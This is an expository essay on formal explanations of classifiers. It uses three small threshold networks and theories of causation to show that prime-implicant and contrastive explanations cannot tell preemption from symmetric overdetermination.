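# Why prime-implicant explanations cannot distinguish preemption from symmetric overdetermination

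## Two networks that compute the same function in different ways

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, a bank's loan model takes figures about an applicant and returns "grant" or "refuse". One branch of research explains such a decision by identifying input values that guarantee it whatever the other inputs are. These values form an abductive explanation, also called a prime-implicant explanation. A contrastive explanation consists of inputs that could overturn the decision if they changed.

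Philosophers of causation have a separate, older problem about effects that have more causes than necessary. In symmetric overdetermination, two causes both produce the effect, and each would have been enough alone. In preemption, one cause produces the effect while another, which would otherwise have produced it, is cut off. A neural network can contain either arrangement, which raises the question of whether abductive and contrastive explanations can distinguish them. Three very small networks are enough to state the problem exactly.

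### Features, units and weights

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines the terms for the input side. A model has features numbered 1 to m, each with its own domain of values, which may be categories, integers or real numbers. The feature space is the set of all combinations of those values. A prediction function assigns an output to every point in the feature space, and a classifier's possible outputs are a finite set of classes. An instance is one point in the feature space together with its prediction, such as an applicant's figures and the resulting refusal.

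A neural network is one kind of machinery for computing a prediction function. It consists of units in layers, and on a given input each unit takes a numerical value, its activation. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the rule for a feedforward network, in which values flow only from earlier layers to later ones, as a recursion. With c for the constants, it reads

activations of layer l = σ(W · activations of layer l−1 + c).

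Here W is a table of weights, one for each connection between a unit in the earlier layer and a unit in the later one. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's total and a negative weight lowers it. The constants c, or biases, shift each unit's total, and σ is a fixed activation function that turns the total into the unit's value.

The networks below use the simplest σ, a threshold. A threshold unit fires (has activation 1) if its weighted sum reaches a set level, and otherwise has activation 0. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, built their nets from "all-or-none" units of this sort and showed how to wire them to compute "p or q", "p and q" and "p and not q". They built everything else from those three and a unit that passes a signal on. The example needs only the passing unit, the "or" and the "and not".

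### Structural equations and interventions

To talk about causes inside a network, it helps to write the network as a set of structural equations, with one equation to compute each variable from others. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals sign in such an equation to an assignment in a programming language. Their example is a forest fire F that starts if lightning L strikes or an arsonist drops a match ML, so that F = max(L, ML), with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The equation runs only one way, in that lightning makes F equal to 1, but a fire that starts for some other reason does not make lightning strike.

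An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations as they were. The experimenter then recomputes everything downstream, except for anything deliberately held fixed. In the forest example, setting ML to 0 represents stopping the arsonist; if lightning also struck, F is still 1. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply the same operation to neural networks and call it a "hard intervention".

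Networks fit this framework with almost no adjustment. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls the translation trivial. In Bleher's account of it, the inputs are the variables that come from outside the model, the activations of the other units are the variables inside it, and the weights, biases and activation functions supply the equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a typical causal question about a network, which is what it would output if someone forced one activation to a chosen value. In the study of weather or economies, the equations are guesses. In a network, as Geiger and colleagues point out, an experimenter can measure and manipulate every variable with perfect precision. Any dispute about the networks below is therefore about how to describe them, since we know how they work.

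### Networks S, P and Q

All three networks take two inputs, x1 and x2, each a number between 0 and 1. A square bracket stands for 1 if the statement inside it is true and for 0 if it is not. The first layer is the same in all three:

a1 = [x1 ≥ ½] and a2 = [x2 ≥ ½].

In all three networks, a1 fires if the first input is at least one half, and a2 fires if the second input is at least one half. The output is also the same, y = b1 OR b2, where b1 and b2 are the two units of the second layer. The networks differ only in how b1 and b2 depend on a1 and a2.

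| Network | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| S (symmetric) | a1 | a2 |
| P | a1 | a2 AND NOT a1 |
| Q (mirror image of P) | a1 AND NOT a2 | a2 |

In S, the second-layer units b1 and b2 copy a1 and a2 respectively. In P, b1 still copies a1, but b2 fires only if a2 fires and a1 does not. Q is P with the two inputs swapped.

The gap between S and P comes down to one weight. As a threshold unit, b2 obeys

b2 = [a2 − w·a1 ≥ ½],

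with w = 0 in S and w = 1 in P. If w is 0, the first input drops out and b2 equals a2. If w is 1, there are three ways for at least one first-layer unit to fire. With a2 alone the sum is 1 and b2 fires; with a1 alone it is −1, and with both it is 0, so in neither of these cases does b2 fire. That is exactly "a2 and not a1". The remaining units need no special treatment: a copying unit is [a1 ≥ ½] or [a2 ≥ ½], and the output is [b1 + b2 ≥ ½].

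We can also read the weight w as inhibition. When a1 fires in P, it raises the level that a2 must reach from ½ to 1½. McCulloch and Pitts first considered inhibition that blocks a unit absolutely, then inhibition that only raises its threshold, and proved that nets of either kind can reproduce the behavior of the other, apart from timing. The inhibition in P is of the second kind, but it amounts to a complete block because a2 can never exceed 1.

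With the equations in place, every unit can be worked out for the four inputs whose coordinates are 0 or 1.

| (x1, x2) | (a1, a2) | (b1, b2) in S | (b1, b2) in P | (b1, b2) in Q | y in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | **(1, 1)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0, 1)** | 1 |

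In every row, y equals a1 OR a2. The four rows cover the whole domain because the first layer's activations depend only on which side of one half each input lies. For instance, (0.7, 0.9) produces the same activations as (1, 1). The three networks therefore give the same output on every input, so they are functionally equivalent. The function is a common example in the literature on formal explanation. For example, *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) works through a classifier that is true if either of two features equals 1.

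The extra weight w in P does not affect the output. If a1 fires, so does b1, and y is 1 whether or not b2 fires. If a1 does not fire, w is multiplied by zero and P runs exactly as S does. The output is therefore a1 OR a2 for any value of w. However, w does affect the activation of b2 at (1, 1), where b2 fires if w is below one half but not if it is above.

McCulloch and Pitts observed that any expression their nets can compute can be computed by an indefinite number of differently wired nets, so none of this is peculiar to threshold units with two inputs. *Neural Network Attributions* describes how to eliminate the hidden units, those between input and output, by substituting their equations into the equations that use them until only inputs and outputs remain. For S, P and Q, the result is the same single equation, y = [x1 ≥ ½ or x2 ≥ ½].

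### Two marksmen

The networks' values differ only in the last row of the table, where both inputs are high, both first-layer units fire, and the output is 1. In that row, the second layer is (1, 1) in S, (1, 0) in P and (0, 1) in Q.

Two marksmen aim at the same target. Let a1 and a2 be whether each man is ready to shoot, b1 and b2 whether each man's bullet strikes, and y whether the target falls. In S at (1, 1), both men are ready, both shoot and both bullets strike. Either bullet alone would have brought the target down, and the two men play the same role. In P, both men are again ready, but the second sees that the first is about to shoot and stands down, so only the first man's bullet strikes. If the first man had not been ready, the second would have shot and the target would still have fallen. Q is the same as P with the men's roles exchanged.

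Intervening on P at (1, 1) confirms that b2 would have turned y on if b1 had been off. Forcing a1 to 0 turns b1 off and b2 on, and b2 keeps y at 1. In S, the same intervention also turns b1 off and leaves y at 1, but b2 was already on and does not change.

Bernstein's *A Closer Look at Trumping* describes redundant causation as a case in which at least one of two events causes the effect and either would have caused it if the other had been absent. Philosophers illustrate such cases with rocks thrown at windows. In overdetermination, Billy's and Suzy's rocks reach the window at the same moment, and each would have shattered it. In early preemption, Suzy sees Billy throw and so doesn't throw her own rock, which means one process stops the other before it is complete. In late preemption, both throw and Billy's rock gets there first.

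P resembles early preemption. The units b1 and b2 are in the same layer, so neither route is faster, but one route in P is interrupted. The first input starts an unbroken chain of firing units, a1, b1 and y. On the second route, a2 fires but b2 does not. In S, both chains are unbroken. This resemblance makes the example interesting, but it is only a resemblance so far, and rival theories of causation explain it in different ways.

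*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011), which introduces a small programming language for causal stories, contains almost the same pair of diagrams. A general and a major both order a private to charge, and he charges. In the first diagram, either order makes the private charge, as in S. In the second, the general's order takes precedence, so there is an extra unit for the major's "effective" order, which fires if the major gives the order and the general does not. That unit has the same equation as b2 in P. The software produced identical tables of orders and outcomes for both diagrams, but its cause-finding routine returned either officer's order for the first and only the general's order for the second. The routine uses one particular theory of causes, so its results don't settle what the causes are, but the example shows that the contrast between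 S and P was not invented to discredit a method of explanation.

Halpern and Hitchcock build a structure similar to P by adding variables to a simpler model. They start with a rock-throwing story that has three variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. The bottle shatters if either throws. They note that this model cannot distinguish two rocks that strike together from a case in which Suzy's strikes first. They therefore add two variables, one for each rock hitting the intact bottle, with Billy's hit equal to 1 only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. Without intervention, their five variables take the same values as a1, a2, b1, b2 and y in P. The one difference in the wiring is that Suzy's hit blocks Billy's in their model, whereas in P the blocking comes from a1, the counterpart of her throw. This difference does not affect any value unless someone intervenes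 directly on her hit or on b1.

They conclude from the case that anyone who claims that one candidate rather than the other was the cause must be able to point to a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. In a murder trial, this variable might be the side on which the bullet entered, and in the networks it is the pair (b1, b2).

Suppose someone feeds (1, 1) to one of these networks, receives the output 1 and asks why. They cannot see the second layer, which holds different values in S, P and Q. They get an explanation of the decision in terms of the two inputs. Can such an explanation show that both routes to the output were active in S, and that in P the first route had shut off the second?

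## What abductive and contrastive explanations say about a decision

The answer depends on the exact definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations, which are easiest to follow for a classifier with only yes-or-no features.

### Implicants and prime implicants

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a classifier that decides college applications from four features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has a high grade average (G) and has work experience (W). It admits an applicant if this formula is true:

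E and (not F or G or W).

Everyone must therefore pass the exam, and first-time applicants also need good grades or work experience.

An implicant of a formula is a combination of feature values that makes the formula true whatever values the other features take. "Passed the exam, has applied before and has a high grade average" is an implicant, because anyone who fits that description gets in. The grades are superfluous, though, since people who passed the exam and have applied before get in whatever their grades. A prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if we drop any of its values. This formula has three prime implicants, each of which combines passing the exam with one other value: having applied before, a high grade average, or work experience.

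One applicant, Greg, passed the exam, has applied before, has a low grade average and has work experience. Two of the three prime implicants are true of him, and these are the abductive explanations of his admission. The third requires a high grade average, so it does not explain his admission, though it could explain another applicant's. The abductive explanations of a rejection are the prime implicants of the formula's negation that are true of the rejected applicant.

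### The quantified definitions

Features can also have more than two values. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, give a definition that covers this case. Let v be the instance, with values v₁ to vₘ, let κ be the classification function, and let c = κ(v) be the decision. A set T of features guarantees the decision if

for every point x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in T, then κ(x) = c.

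An abductive explanation is a set T that meets this condition and has no proper subset that also meets it.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of the instance's values such that the remaining values no longer guarantee the decision. With a quantifier, this means that a set U of features can change the decision if

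for some point x in the feature space: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside U, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is a set U that meets this condition and has no proper subset that does. For Greg, {E} is one, because he would be rejected if he had failed the exam. The other is {F, W}, because he would also be rejected if he were a first-time applicant without work experience, but changing only one of those two facts would not change the decision.

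Both formulas represent the classifier only by its output function, κ. Their other terms are the feature space and the instance, which concern the inputs, and logical symbols. Liu and Lorini (2021) make this restriction explicit in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, where a classifier has input variables and one output variable, with no intermediate variables that depend on the inputs and influence the output. They add that many disputes in the theory of causation therefore don't arise, because those disputes need a more complex causal structure. The units b1 and b2 of the two-input networks are such intermediate variables, and neither formula contains them.

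### From compiled classifiers to solver queries

Prime-implicant explanations have deliberately left out a classifier's internal workings from the start. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced them in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, for classifiers that estimate the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. They observed that any such classifier, however it is implemented, specifies a function from features to "yes" or "no". Their method compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph in which one follows a branch for each feature until reaching an answer. The diagram gives the same decision as the classifier on every input, and a program then extracts the explanations from it.

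One test case was a classifier that guesses a US congressman's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, there were 30 minimal explanations, and the two shortest had nine votes each. There can be this many because an explanation is minimal if it has no superfluous features, even if another explanation is shorter. The method's weakness is the compilation step, which is NP-hard even for the simplest classifiers of this type, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

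In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided compilation by writing the classifier as a set of constraints and querying a solver for each explanation, which let them explain small neural networks. They trained four networks on the same voting data and obtained explanations of three to five votes for the same congressman. They suggested that neural networks may generalize better than Bayesian classifiers, but a shorter explanation only shows that fewer votes are enough to force that network's output. The networks computed a different function from the Bayesian classifier, and possibly from one another, so there was no reason to expect the explanations to match.

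Darwiche and Hirth then developed a general theory, in which the "complete reason" for a decision is the disjunction of all its abductive explanations. Greg's complete reason is

E and (not F or W).

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, showed that contrastive explanations come from the same formula. It can be read as a list of requirements, which are called prime implicates. Greg had to pass the exam, and he had to have applied before or have work experience. Each requirement corresponds to one contrastive explanation, because breaking it changes the decision. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends compilation to classifiers with more than two classes.

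### Finding one explanation by deletion

The solver-based method of 2018 finds an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and removing those it can do without.

1. Fix every feature at its value in the instance. This guarantees the decision, since only one input is left.
2. Choose a feature and free it, while the other fixed features stay fixed.
3. Ask a solver whether any input that agrees with the fixed values gets a different decision.
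4. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end are an abductive explanation.

For a neural network, the solver needs a description of the whole computation, including every hidden unit and weight. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks of rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They wrote a few constraints for each unit, then added the fixed inputs and the requirement that the output differ from c. If no assignment of values satisfies all the constraints, the decision cannot change while those inputs stay fixed. The result of an exact query therefore depends only on whether some permitted input leads to a different output, even though the solver is given the whole network.

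The algorithm needs only one pass through the features because fixing more features never destroys a guarantee. If freeing a feature could change the decision at one step, it could still change the decision later, when fewer features are fixed. As Huang and colleagues point out, this also makes it much easier to check that an explanation is minimal, because it is enough to try removing each feature separately, without testing every subset.

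At (1, 1), the algorithm starts with both x1 and x2 fixed at 1. Suppose it tries freeing x1 first. With x2 still at 1, the output is 1 whatever x1 is, so x1 stays free. It then tries freeing x2, but with both inputs free, (0, 0) gives the output 0, so x2 has to stay fixed. The algorithm returns {x2}. If it had tried x2 first, it would have returned {x1}, so only the order of the features determines which of the two explanations it returns. A user who sees only {x2} might conclude that the second input caused the output, even if the network is P, where the first input blocks the second.

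For images too, the explanation depends on the order in which features are removed. Ignatiev and colleagues explained why a network classified a handwritten digit as a 1 or a 3, with each pixel as a feature. When they removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. It was logically correct but gave little hint of why the image looked like that digit. Starting with the pixels farthest from the center, or with the dark ones, gave different explanations. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

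Boumazouza and colleagues show that it is unsound to test every feature separately and free all those that pass, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. In the two-input example at (1, 1), freeing either x1 or x2 alone can't change the decision, but freeing both can. We therefore can't use separate tests to avoid choosing an order.

### What the method costs on larger networks

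The deletion algorithm makes one solver query per feature, and each query can be slow. In the 2018 experiments, the networks for handwritten digits had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished only two digits at a time. Computing an explanation still took an average of about 53 seconds with the better type of solver, and the explanations contained an average of about 64% of the 784 pixels. The search for an explanation with the fewest pixels didn't finish within an hour for any image.

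Many later methods make the problem easier by narrowing the guarantee. They let the free features take only values within a small distance of the original, so "for every point x in the feature space" becomes "for every point x near v". This can greatly change the explanation. In the two-input networks at (1, 1), if each input can move by at most 0.1, the output is always 1, so the empty set is the only abductive explanation and there is no contrastive explanation. Neither input matters unless the inputs can fall below one half.

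Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this local guarantee and also shrink the network. They merge units that behave similarly and keep track of the error that merging introduces. If a set of features is sufficient for the smaller network, it is provably sufficient for the original. If it isn't, the program looks for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits some of the merged units and tries again. The final explanation is minimal for the original network. They measured the average time per image on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB):

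| Images | Original network | With merged units |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

Faster methods exist, but they do not guarantee that the features they select are sufficient. Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, which looks for sufficient features by sampling inputs. It took at most a little over a second per image, but the features it selected were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

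*FAME* keeps the guarantee of sufficiency but relaxes minimality. The program calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help another class overtake the predicted one, then frees a batch of pixels if their combined contributions are too small to close the gap. These limits can be too high, so the program may keep some pixels that it could have freed. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels fixed on average. An earlier exact method, VERIX+, took 185 seconds and left 338. The faster method could produce a smaller set because a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. A final exact run to ensure minimality raised the time to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller than those of VERIX+, but they were larger on one of the four networks compared, the fully connected traffic-sign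 network.

Bassan and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. This is clear progress from a single layer of 20 units, but these are still modest image classifiers. They acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. The times in the two papers are not directly comparable because they come from different verifiers.

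### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

Once we have all the abductive explanations of a decision, we can work out all the contrastive ones without consulting the classifier again, and vice versa. This is possible because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the reverse also holds, as Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from being a hitting set.

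Greg's two abductive explanations use the features {E, F} and {E, W}. Their only minimal hitting sets are {E}, since E is in both, and {F, W}, which has one feature from each. These two sets are his contrastive explanations.

The proof, like the deletion algorithm, relies on the fact that fixing more features never destroys a guarantee. Suppose T guarantees the decision but shares no feature with some contrastive explanation U. Freeing only the features in U leaves all of T fixed, so the decision can't change, which contradicts the definition of a contrastive explanation. Any set that guarantees the decision must therefore share a feature with every contrastive explanation.

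Now suppose T does not guarantee the decision. Then some change to the features outside T alters the decision, so those features include a minimal set that can be changed to alter it. That minimal set is a contrastive explanation that T does not hit. A set therefore guarantees the decision if and only if it hits every contrastive explanation, so the minimal sets that guarantee the decision are the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation. Exchanging the roles of the two kinds of explanation gives the other half of the theorem.

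Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. They start from the contradiction that the instance has all its actual values but the classifier doesn't return c. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of values that is enough to produce the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. Programs that list both types of set already existed and need only minor changes to list the explanations of a decision.

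### The explanations at (1, 1) and (0, 1)

We can now list every explanation for the two-input function, which returns 1 if at least one input is one half or more.

| (x1, x2) | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| (0, 1) | 1 | {x2} | {x2} |
| (1, 0) | 1 | {x1} | {x1} |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |

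At (1, 1), fixing x1 at 1 guarantees the output, and so does fixing x2 at 1. Fixing neither does not, because (0, 0) gives 0. Changing either input alone does not change the output, so the only contrastive explanation contains both. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues includes essentially the same case, a model that takes two integers and returns class 1 unless both are zero or less. For the integers 3 and 2, the decision has two explanations, one for each integer.

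At (0, 1), fixing x2 at 1 guarantees the output, but fixing x1 at 0 does not, because the output then depends on x2. Lowering x2 alone below one half changes the output. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it is in at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it is in all of them. At (0, 1), x2 is therefore necessary and x1 is irrelevant, whereas at (1, 1) both inputs are relevant and neither is necessary.

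Because the inputs here are numbers, changing the features in a contrastive explanation does not always alter the decision. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.7) changes both inputs and leaves the output at 1. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) discusses this limitation and proposes explanations that include ranges of values. For this function, such an explanation would replace "x1 is 1" with "x1 is at least one half". This is more informative about the function, but at (1, 1) it would still apply equally to both inputs.

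Darwiche and Hirth also set a rule for saying that a classifier made a decision "because" of certain features: those features must be the decision's only abductive explanation. If we treat each input as simply high or low, the output at (0, 1) is 1 because x2 is high. At (1, 1), we can't say under this rule that the output is 1 because x1 is high, or because x2 is. We can say that the output would be 1 even if x1 were low, because x2 is high, and the same with the inputs reversed. In the story of the two marksmen, the target would have fallen even if the first man had not been ready, because the second man was. This is true whether both men shot or the second stood down, but if the second stood down, most people would still say that the target fell because of the first man.

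## Preemption and symmetric overdetermination under rival accounts of causation

The judgment about the marksmen is an intuition, and philosophers disagree about which definition of causation supports it. The simplest definition is the but-for test, under which an event c caused an event e if e would not have happened without c. Halpern and Hitchcock call it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases, and note that it has problems with both overdetermination and preemption. In S and P at (1, 1), lowering either x1 or x2 alone leaves the output at 1, so under this test neither input is a cause of the output in either network.

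At (0, 1), lowering x2 turns the output off, so x2 = 1 is a but-for cause. All the theories below accept it as a cause, but they disagree about (1, 1).

### Kinds of redundant causation

Suppose c₁, c₂ and e all happen. The two candidate causes are redundant if e would still have happened without c₁ and without c₂, taken singly, but not without both. To check this for two inputs, we need only the outputs at (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The inputs are therefore redundant at (1, 1) in both S and P.

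The two networks differ in whether each candidate cause completes a process that leads to the effect. A process here is a chain of events, each sufficient in the circumstances for the next. In symmetric overdetermination, c₁ and c₂ each complete a process that ends in e, and neither cuts off the other. In preemption, c₁ completes its process and c₂ does not, although c₂ would have done so if c₁ had been absent. In S, both inputs complete a process. In P, the second input's process reaches a2, but b2 does not fire, though it would have fired if x1 had been low.

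David Lewis classified preemption by when the backup process fails. In early preemption, it fails before the main process finishes. In McDonald's example from *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, Billy doesn't throw his rock because Suzy throws hers.

In late preemption, the backup process fails only because the effect has already happened. The legal scholar Richard Wright described two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives. Nothing stops fire B on the way, but there is no house left for it to burn. Halpern and Pearl remark in *Causes and Explanations* (2008; journal version 2005) that many juries would call fire A the actual cause. Ned Hall's example of two rocks thrown at a bottle, in which Suzy's gets there first, has the same form.

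Jonathan Schaffer argued for a further kind of preemption, trumping, in which nothing interrupts either process. In his example, Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog at midnight, and Morgana casts the same spell at 6 p.m. By the laws of magic, only the first spell of the day takes effect. The prince becomes a frog, apparently because of Merlin's spell, although nothing interrupted Morgana's. Bernstein argues that supposed cases of trumping are either overdetermination or early preemption.

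In another standard trumping story, a general and a major both order a private to charge. But how the story is classified depends largely on how it is described. Walkingshaw and Erwig's model includes an extra variable that gives the story the same structure as P and makes it a case of early preemption.

### Sufficient conditions

One family of theories defines causes in terms of sufficient conditions for their effects. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, argues that a cause need not be necessary or sufficient on its own. In his example, a short circuit causes a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because it also took flammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler. But those other conditions were sufficient when combined with the short circuit, and not without it.

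Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. "Necessary" here means only that the larger condition would not be sufficient without this part.

The values in an abductive explanation also fit the description of an INUS condition. The explanation is sufficient because it guarantees the decision, and each of its values is a necessary part of it because it is minimal. When a decision has several abductive explanations, no single one is necessary. For example, Greg got into college because he passed the exam and had applied before. Having applied before would not have got him in by itself, but it was a necessary part of that sufficient combination, and his work experience could have taken its place. Having applied before is therefore an INUS condition of his admission.

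Mackie's account differs from abductive explanation in two ways, but neither matters here. Mackie considered what is sufficient under the laws of nature in a given background, whereas an abductive explanation must guarantee the decision at every point in the feature space. In a network the equations serve as the laws, so the two requirements coincide. The second difference is that each abductive explanation at (1, 1) contains only one value, which is sufficient alone and so isn't the "insufficient part" that an INUS condition requires. Mackie allowed for this by requiring a cause to be *at least* an INUS condition, a requirement that factors sufficient by themselves also meet.

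By this standard, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are both causes of the output in S, which is reasonable. But they are also both causes in P, because the same two abductive explanations apply. This is the preemption counterexample that Lewis raised against theories of this type. A preempted event belongs to a sufficient condition, because it would have produced the effect in the circumstances if nothing had blocked it, but it did not cause the effect.

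Mackie's full analysis of particular events avoids this result by also requiring that no other sufficient condition was present on the occasion. But at (1, 1) the other input always supplies one, so neither input is a cause in S or in P. The theory therefore treats the two networks alike with or without this requirement.

Wright developed a related test for the law, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), A is a cause of B under this test if A is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for B. By this definition alone, x2 = 1 still passes in P, because it forms a sufficient set by itself. Wright handles such cases by requiring that the set's process actually ran to completion. Fire B could have burned the house down only if the house had still been standing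 when it arrived, so any sufficient set containing fire B must include that condition, which did not hold.

To apply this reply to P, we have to ask why x2 = 1 guarantees the output. There are two possibilities:

- If x1 is low, a1 is off, so a2 turns on b2, and b2 turns on y.
- If x1 is high, a1 turns on b1, and b1 turns on y.

So x2 = 1 guarantees that b1 or b2 fires, but it doesn't guarantee either one in particular. When x1 = 1, the output comes entirely from the first route. In S, by contrast, x2 = 1 guarantees a2, a2 guarantees b2, and b2 guarantees y.

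We can therefore apply Wright's test one unit at a time, checking whether the actual conditions were enough for the next unit to fire. In S at (1, 1), both inputs reach y in this way. In P, x1 reaches y through a1 and b1. The second input reaches only a2, because b2 cannot fire while a1 is on. So only x1 is a cause in P, which agrees with intuition.

The test now gives the right answers, but only because it uses b2. We can know that x2 = 1 is sufficient without knowing whether the process that starts from x2 was completed. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives a formal definition based on NESS and conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition discussed below. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

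### Chains of dependence

Lewis kept the idea behind the but-for test but applied it to each step in a chain of events. In his 1973 theory, c causes e if a chain of events leads from c to e and each event after c depends on the one before, meaning that it would not have happened without it. The effect need not depend directly on c.

In a network, we can test each link with an intervention. To ask what would have happened if b1 had not fired, we force b1 to 0 and leave a1 as it was. We don't reason backward that a1 must have been off too. For P at (1, 1), the chain from x1 has three links:

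1. If x1 had been low, a1 would have been off.
2. If a1 had been off, b1 would have been off.
3. If b1 had been off, y would have been off. With b1 forced to 0, a1 is still on and still blocks b2, so neither b1 nor b2 fires.

Every link holds, so x1 = 1 is a cause, even though y would still be 1 if x1 had been low. The chain from x2 stops at a2, because turning a2 off changes neither b2, which is already off, nor y, which stays on. The theory therefore gives the intuitive verdict on P.

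It does worse on S. If b1 had not fired, b2 would still have turned on the output, and vice versa. Both chains of dependence therefore fail at the last step, so neither input counts as a cause. Lewis set symmetric overdetermination aside because he had no firm opinion about it and so thought it useless as a test of his theory.

The success with P also depends on a detail of the wiring. Suppose we move b2 to a later layer and have b1 rather than a1 block it, so that b2 = a2 AND NOT b1. Each unit still has the same value as in P at every input. But if we force b1 to 0 at (1, 1), b2 is no longer blocked, so it fires and y stays at 1. The third link then fails, and x1 is no longer a cause according to the theory, although it is hard to believe that moving one connection could make that difference.

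Halpern and Pearl introduced a rock-throwing model with a variable for each hit. It has this second kind of wiring, since Suzy's hit blocks Billy's. They find the same problem in a version that follows the bottle through time, where Suzy's rock arrives at time 1 and Billy's at time 2. If the bottle had not been in pieces at time 1, Billy's rock would have broken it at time 2, so its state at time 2 does not depend on its state at time 1. No chain of dependence runs from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle. Lewis later amended the theory to deal with such cases.

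The chain rule also gives some counterintuitive causes. In another story by Hall, a doctor gives Billy medicine on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not treat him again. One dose cures him, but two would kill him. Tuesday's lack of treatment depends on Monday's treatment, and Billy's being alive on Wednesday depends on Tuesday's lack of treatment, so by the chain rule Monday's treatment caused him to be alive on Wednesday. But his disease was not fatal, and without Monday's treatment he would have received a single dose on Tuesday and lived. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect.

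### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl's approach is to test dependence while holding part of the situation fixed. There are three versions of their definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, and they differ in what they allow us to hold fixed. The latest, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is the simplest. A set of variables X, with its actual values, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

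1. The variables in X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is a set W of variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome does not occur if we change X to some other values and hold every variable in W at its actual value.
3. No proper subset of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty and X has only one member, this is just the but-for test. Halpern motivates the rule about actual values by noting that we appeal to what actually happened when we say that Suzy broke the bottle because her rock hit it and Billy's did not. The definition therefore lets us hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, but does not let us imagine that Billy never threw.

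In P at (1, 1), b2 is actually 0, so we can hold it there. If we then lower x1, a1 and b1 turn off, b2 cannot take over, and y becomes 0. So x1 = 1 is a cause. Lowering x2 turns off only a2, and b1 keeps y at 1. Holding other variables at their actual values cannot change this, because the actual value of b1 is 1. So x2 = 1 is not a cause. The pair of inputs is not a cause either, because a smaller subset, x1 alone, meets the condition.

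Halpern discusses a forest fire with almost the same structure. The fire starts if lightning strikes or if a variable B equals 1, and B is 1 if an arsonist drops a match and lightning does not strike. When there is both lightning and a match, all three versions of the definition count only the lightning as a cause, and the match isn't even part of one. This definition also gives the right verdict when b1 rather than a1 blocks b2, because once b2 is fixed at 0, it no longer matters what was blocking it.

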